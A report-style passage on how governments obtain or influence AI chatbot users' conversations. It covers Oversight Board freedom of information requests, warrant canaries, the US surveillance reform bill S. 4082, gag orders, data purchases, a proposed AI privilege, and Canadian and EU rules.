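In 2026 the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funded to review difficult content decisions, sent freedom of information requests to 16 government agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain (Asare-Kyei, 2026, *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change*). The Board asked whether they had sought users' prompts, data about prompts or the answers people received, and whether they had tried to influence what chatbots say.

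Fifteen agencies replied, but none provided the information. Most, including all those in Brazil and Germany, said they didn't have it or had no relevant policy. London's Metropolitan Police would neither confirm nor deny that it held most of the information, citing national security and criminal investigations among its reasons. India's Election Commission cited trade secrets. Britain's technology department said the request would cost too much to answer, and didn't reply after the Board narrowed it.

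Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had given the same reason for refusing almost identical questions from an unnamed person in April. Ofcom estimated in *Freedom of Information request* (2026) that the required search of two years of emails and meetings with several AI companies would take more than 18 hours, the legal limit.

Some of these answers may be true. A communications regulator may never have asked for anyone's prompts, and in Germany the Board contacted only the telecoms and energy network regulator, not the police. British intelligence agencies would be more likely to want this information, but the Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to them. The refusals are therefore weak evidence of secret collection, but they do show that the public can't use these requests to check the providers' figures.

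### How a warrant canary works

A warrant canary, named after the birds that miners carried to detect poisonous gas, is a regularly published statement that a provider has never received a secret order. Suppose a provider publishes one on the first day of every month, with a cryptographic signature and a recent news headline to show that it is new. If a secret order arrives in May, the provider publishes nothing in June. Careful readers may then guess that it received an order, even though it hasn't announced one.

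The legal theory is that a government can forbid a company from speaking but can't force it to lie. American courts have long limited the government's power to make people express things they don't believe. In 1943, for example, the Supreme Court ruled that schools could not force children to salute the flag. An order to keep publishing a false canary would go further, because the company would have to deceive its customers.

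A judge might answer that a canary is just a signal the company arranged in advance. If a gag order forbids a company from revealing a demand, removing a sentence to reveal it could be just as illegal as announcing it. Moxie Marlinspike, who later founded the AI assistant Confer, wrote that every lawyer he had asked expected the two to have the same legal consequences. The Twitter ruling also shows that courts may accept national security as a reason to restrict what companies publish. But that case was about stopping a company from publishing information, which is easier to justify than forcing it to lie. No American court has publicly decided whether the government can make a company keep publishing a canary that is no longer true.

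Canary statements may be harder to defend legally in other countries. A 2015 Australian law makes it a crime to reveal whether a certain type of warrant for journalists' data exists. A company there can't safely publish a canary about those warrants, even if it has never received one.

Canaries have disappeared several times, and the reason was not always clear:

- **Apple** stated in its first transparency report, in 2013, that it had never received an order under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the power behind the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. Later reports omitted the sentence. Apple might have received an order, but the government had also just introduced its rules on reporting bands.
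- **Reddit** left a similar statement out of the report it published in March 2016. Its chief executive said he had been advised not to comment either way.
- **Riseup**, which provides email to activists, failed to update its canary in late 2016. Some users feared that the government was monitoring the whole service. In February 2017 Riseup explained that it had received two sealed FBI warrants, both for accounts linked to extortion.

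Riseup's users could correctly infer from the missing canary that it had received a secret order, but a canary can't show whether an order concerns one criminal or everyone, which is what they most needed to know. A canary also works only once unless the company can later explain what happened, and a large provider is likely to receive a secret order eventually.

Readers can also see a warning where none was intended. OpenAI's report for the second half of 2024 had no national-security section, but the one a year later did. OpenAI might have received its first national-security demand in between, or it might just have changed the format. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, is clearer. It reports "None" for every half-year from 2020 to mid-2025, so users would have good reason to wonder why if it switched to "0–249".

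No major AI provider appears to publish a warrant canary. In a feature request titled *Warrant Canary*, a user asked Venice, an AI provider that advertises privacy, to start one and included a draft written by DeepSeek. The draft says that Venice has received no secret orders and has not modified its systems to enable surveillance. The second statement would cover capability orders, which the transparency reports leave out. But a company that had secretly agreed to help a government could leave both statements on its website.

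## Laws that would limit secret demands

Transparency reports and warrant canaries can warn users only after a company has received a demand. A law could stop the government from making some demands, or require it to convince a judge first.

The most detailed American proposal is the *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (S. 4082). Senator Ron Wyden introduced it in March 2026 with another Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, and two Republicans, Mike Lee and Cynthia Lummis. It would extend Section 702 until April 2030 with new limits. It would also change the rules for ordinary federal investigations, and that part mentions chatbots by name.

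The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee the same day, and it had not become law by early December. If it expires when the current Congress ends in January, its sponsors would have to introduce it again. They would also have to revise it, because it amends a version of Section 702 that has since lapsed.

Two rival reform bills, the SAFE Act and the Protect Liberty Act, contain similar limits on Section 702. In a letter to congressional leaders, *45-day Extension of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* (2026), more than 70 civil society groups compared all three and complained that the leaders had refused to allow votes on reforms. Another bill, H.R. 8035, would renew Section 702 unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service. Wyden told Sledge in November that he had never felt so close to real reform.

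### A firm warrant rule for chats

Federal agents already tend to get a warrant for chats, but courts haven't settled whether the Stored Communications Act requires one. S. 4082 would require a warrant for any "search query record". The term covers records of a "query term or instruction" that someone gave to a service such as a search engine, voice assistant or "chat bot", and of the service's response.

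The rule would apply to every "online service provider", including any "interactive computer service". That category comes from a 1996 law and covers almost any service that gives many people access to a server. A court would therefore no longer have to decide whether talking to a computer counts as communication.

The definition fits prompts and answers well, but it is less clear whether it covers what a provider infers about a user. For example, a note that a user likes specialty tea doesn't necessarily reveal any instruction the user gave. The bill also has special rules for collecting future browsing and location records, but none for future prompts. Agents who wanted to copy prompts as they arrived would still face the existing uncertainty about wiretap law.

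A much larger gap is that these changes apply only to federal agencies. State and local police, who do most criminal investigation in the United States, would remain under the old rules. The bill copies those rules into a separate section, including a 1986 distinction that gives weaker protection to messages stored for more than 180 days. A city detective and an FBI agent could therefore face different requirements for the same conversation. Court decisions such as *Warshak* and the providers' own policies would still put pressure on the detective to get a warrant.

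### Reverse searches and notice to users

Under S. 4082, an agent using a subpoena for account details would have to identify the customer by name, address, internet address or account identifier. The agent could not use a subpoena to ask who typed a particular prompt.

The bill has no section on reverse searches, so a warrant could still demand the identities of everyone who had asked about a protest. Judges would have to decide whether the Fourth Amendment allows that. New York legislators have proposed complete bans on reverse searches, starting with location searches in 2020. A complete ban on searches by prompt would protect the protesters, but it would also have blocked the warrant for the suspected forum administrator, which Pfefferkorn considered properly limited. A better rule might require police to show that the prompt very probably came from one person involved in the crime.

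The bill does little about gag orders. It confirms that a provider "may notify" a customer about a demand unless a gag order forbids it, but it would not require anyone to tell the customer when the order ends. Another proposal, the NDO Fairness Act, would limit how long gag orders last and require the government to notify the customer afterwards. The House passed versions in 2022 and 2023, but the Senate did not.

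Federal wiretap law already requires the judge to ensure, in most cases, that the people named in a wiretap order learn about it within 90 days after the wiretap ends, though the judge can postpone this. A similar rule for AI chats would make secrecy temporary in criminal cases. It would not help most Section 702 targets, whom the government never has to notify.

### Court approval of what a provider must do

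It is unclear whether Section 702 allows the government to order Meta to alter a private version of Muse so that its servers copy a foreign target's conversations. Under the U.S. Senate bill, the government would have to show that the help was necessary, "narrowly tailored" and not an undue burden on Meta or on customers who were not targets. Meta could refuse unless the surveillance court had explicitly approved the method and sent it an order describing the work.

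The court could still approve the change, and its approval would be secret. According to the bill-summary website CongressDocket, the court would usually have to appoint an independent technical adviser when the government wanted to use a new technology. The government would have to publish significant opinions within 180 days. It has already missed a deadline for publishing the court's March opinion, so another deadline without a penalty may have little effect.

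The requirement also covers only Section 702, so it would not apply to a wiretap order or to the kind of order the FBI obtained against Apple in 2016.

S. 4082 would also repeal the broad category of providers that Congress added in 2024 and cancel any directives that depended on it. This would help companies that merely have access to communications equipment, but probably not the provider of an assistant that sends email, because the older categories would remain.

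Companies could publish more about the orders they receive. They could report the number of orders in bands of 200, starting at one instead of zero, and give exact figures above 1,000. They could also state whether they had received a Section 702 directive in the previous 180 days. This would let an AI provider legally publish something close to a warrant canary, but the provider could still publish nothing.

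### Searching and buying data

All three reform bills would require a warrant or similar court order before officials read Americans' communications collected under Section 702. The coalition argues in its letter that internal rules have failed, because the FBI used an "advanced filter function" to search the data and treated those searches as exempt.

S. 4082 would make such evasion harder by defining a search as any use of terms to retrieve the data, whether manual or automated. According to CongressDocket, its limits would also apply when a significant purpose of the search was to find information about people in the United States. These limits would probably cover an analyst who asked a language model to find protest organisers without entering anyone's name.

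Another part of the bill would bar federal law enforcement agencies from buying Americans' personal data, and a separate section would restrict intelligence agencies. The ban covers "derived data" and anonymous data that someone could link to a person, so it would apply to both raw chats from a browser extension and the "insights" a broker drew from them.

An exception could weaken this by letting an agency buy a larger collection that includes Americans' data if it can't reasonably exclude that data and limits how it uses it. Anonymous chats often don't reveal the writer's nationality, so an agency could argue that a whole database of them qualifies for the exception.

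*US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports on a narrower proposal to ban the sale of health and location data that people enter into AI systems. Such a ban could also keep the data from foreign governments, which aren't bound by American limits on federal purchases.

### A privilege for conversations with assistants

Legal privilege lets people keep certain conversations, such as those with their lawyer, out of court. Sam Altman has called for an "AI privilege" because people ask assistants about legal and medical problems. He also had a business reason, since OpenAI was then fighting the *New York Times* over users' chats.

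American courts have not created such a privilege. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude were not protected. The judge reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that the defendant could not expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to give data to the authorities. S. 4082 has no section on privilege.

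Legislators could create a privilege for particular uses, such as preparing a legal defence or discussing an illness. It would need exceptions. A client's privilege doesn't cover getting a lawyer's help with a future crime, and many therapists are allowed or required to warn others about a dangerous patient. Without a similar exception, the privilege could make it harder for an AI provider to report someone planning a shooting.

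Even a well-designed privilege would mainly limit what prosecutors can use, so an intelligence agency that never takes a case to court could still learn a great deal from the conversation.

### Who could enforce these rules

| Guarantee | Who could enforce it | What could remain secret |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant for chats | The provider, by refusing to comply without one | The demand, while a gag order lasts |
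| Notice after a gag order | The court that issued the order | The demand, until the notice arrives |
| Approval of technical help | The provider, in the surveillance court | The target, the method and perhaps the ruling |
| Narrower definition of providers | A company that receives a directive | Which companies have received one |
| Ban on buying data | Mainly inspectors and Congress, since the broker wants the sale | The purchase, unless someone discovers it |
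| Privilege | The user, when prosecutors try to use the chat | Anything an agency collects but never uses in court |

Users can rarely enforce limits on intelligence agencies. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the journalists, lawyers and activists who brought it couldn't show that the government was certain to collect their messages. The programme's secrecy made this almost impossible to prove.

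S. 4082 would let some people sue without it. According to CongressDocket, they could qualify by regularly exchanging foreign intelligence information with foreigners abroad and taking reasonable steps to avoid surveillance. They could instead show a reasonable basis to believe that federal officials had violated their rights, were violating them or soon would. The change covers only Americans and people in the United States, so it would help an American reporter with sources in Iran but not the sources.

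### Canada and the European Union

While some American legislators try to limit access, Canada's government has sought more of it. It proposed new powers in Bill C-2 in June 2025 and, after criticism, introduced a revised version in March 2026 as Bill C-22. Both bills define an electronic service broadly enough to include one that creates, stores or processes information, which would easily cover an AI assistant offered to Canadians, though neither bill was written specifically for AI.

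C-22 would let the government designate "core providers" and require them to build and maintain ways for the authorities to obtain data. As introduced, it would also let a minister issue secret orders to other providers if the Intelligence Commissioner, an independent official, approved. A provider would not have to create a "systemic vulnerability". As in Australia, the strength of that protection would depend largely on whether the phrase covered a change to shared servers that affected only one user's prompts.

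The European Union's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since August 2026, lets a judge in one member state order a provider in another to produce data. A French judge, for example, can send an order directly to a company's office in Ireland, although the Irish authorities can object in some cases. The provider normally has ten days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency.

The regulation covers services that store or process data for their users, but only if storage is a "defining component" of the service. An assistant with saved chats, files and memories probably meets this test, though a provider could argue that a temporary chat does not. The regulation is stronger than S. 4082 on notice because the authority requesting the data must inform the person concerned. National law may, however, let the authority delay or omit this notice.

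The European Commission also published a plan in June 2025 for wider access to data, including work on encryption. The plan outlined future proposals and imposed no obligations on AI companies.

### The objections of police and intelligence agencies

Agencies fear that warrants would slow them down in urgent cases. An investigator may have only a name from a foreign suspect's messages, which is enough to justify a quick search but not to show probable cause. If the investigator has to wait, the lead may lose its value. The Bulwark's *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where's Congress?* argues for renewing Section 702 without reforms because an attack could come within months.

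The bill's exceptions for emergencies, consent and defence against cyberattacks address part of this objection. According to CongressDocket's summary, the bill restricts reading protected information that a search returns, so officials might learn that the database contained something before applying for an order. The FBI's reported searches for Americans averaged about 20 a day in 2025, and a court could probably handle the applications if only some of those searches found anything. But the agencies would still lose some leads, because officials could not read search results on the basis of an early suspicion that was neither urgent nor strong enough to convince a judge.

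Wyden (2026) wrote that he had never heard a convincing security argument against the requirement in all his years on the intelligence committee. He added that searches in the category that includes politicians, activists and journalists had more than tripled in 2025, and that the FBI had refused to explain why. The coalition's letter mentions an earlier search for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. These cases are a strong argument for having someone outside the FBI approve the searches.

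About 40 former senior officials did not want Congress to attach the proposed limits on data purchases to the FISA renewal, calling them "fundamentally distinct from FISA," according to the digest *IC Oversight & Authorities* (2026). They have a point about legislative procedure, but an agency that can't search its own database without a warrant would have more reason to buy similar data elsewhere.

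Telling users about past demands can also expose investigative methods. A suspect who learns that police found him through a prompt may warn his associates to stop using assistants. A judge can delay notice while that danger lasts, as judges already do with wiretaps, but permanent secrecy in every case would be much harder to justify.

### Promises, contracts and statutes

OpenAI has a policy of rejecting demands that don't identify an account, but a provider can easily change such a promise. American regulators can punish companies that deceive their customers, but they are unlikely to do so if the government secretly ordered the deception.

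A customer can sue a provider that breaks a contract, and a contract protects customers best when it limits what the provider stores. Business customers whose contracts prevented OpenAI from keeping their prompts were not subject to the preservation order in the *New York Times* case. A promise to resist the government is weaker, because a valid court order usually overrides it. A contract also binds only the companies that sign it. When Anthropic insisted on limits for Claude, the Pentagon turned to other suppliers.

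Unlike officials' assurances, a statute can bind every provider and agency at once, and it gives a company's lawyers grounds to refuse an improper demand. The Justice Department promised to apply the 2024 definition of providers narrowly, and Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the intelligence committee, promised to work on fixing it. More than two years later, the broad wording is unchanged. Demand Progress, an advocacy group, argues that such promises "simply cannot substitute for individualized judicial review".

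Judges can enforce a statute only if they know what the government is doing. The Lithuanian judge who approved the copying of ANOM's server didn't know that police controlled it. The US surveillance court usually hears only from the government, so the bill would give outside advisers a larger role.

A legislature can also change the law once a case becomes inconvenient, as Australia's did while the ANOM defendants' appeal was pending. In China, a company that thinks a demand is illegal has no independent court to ask.
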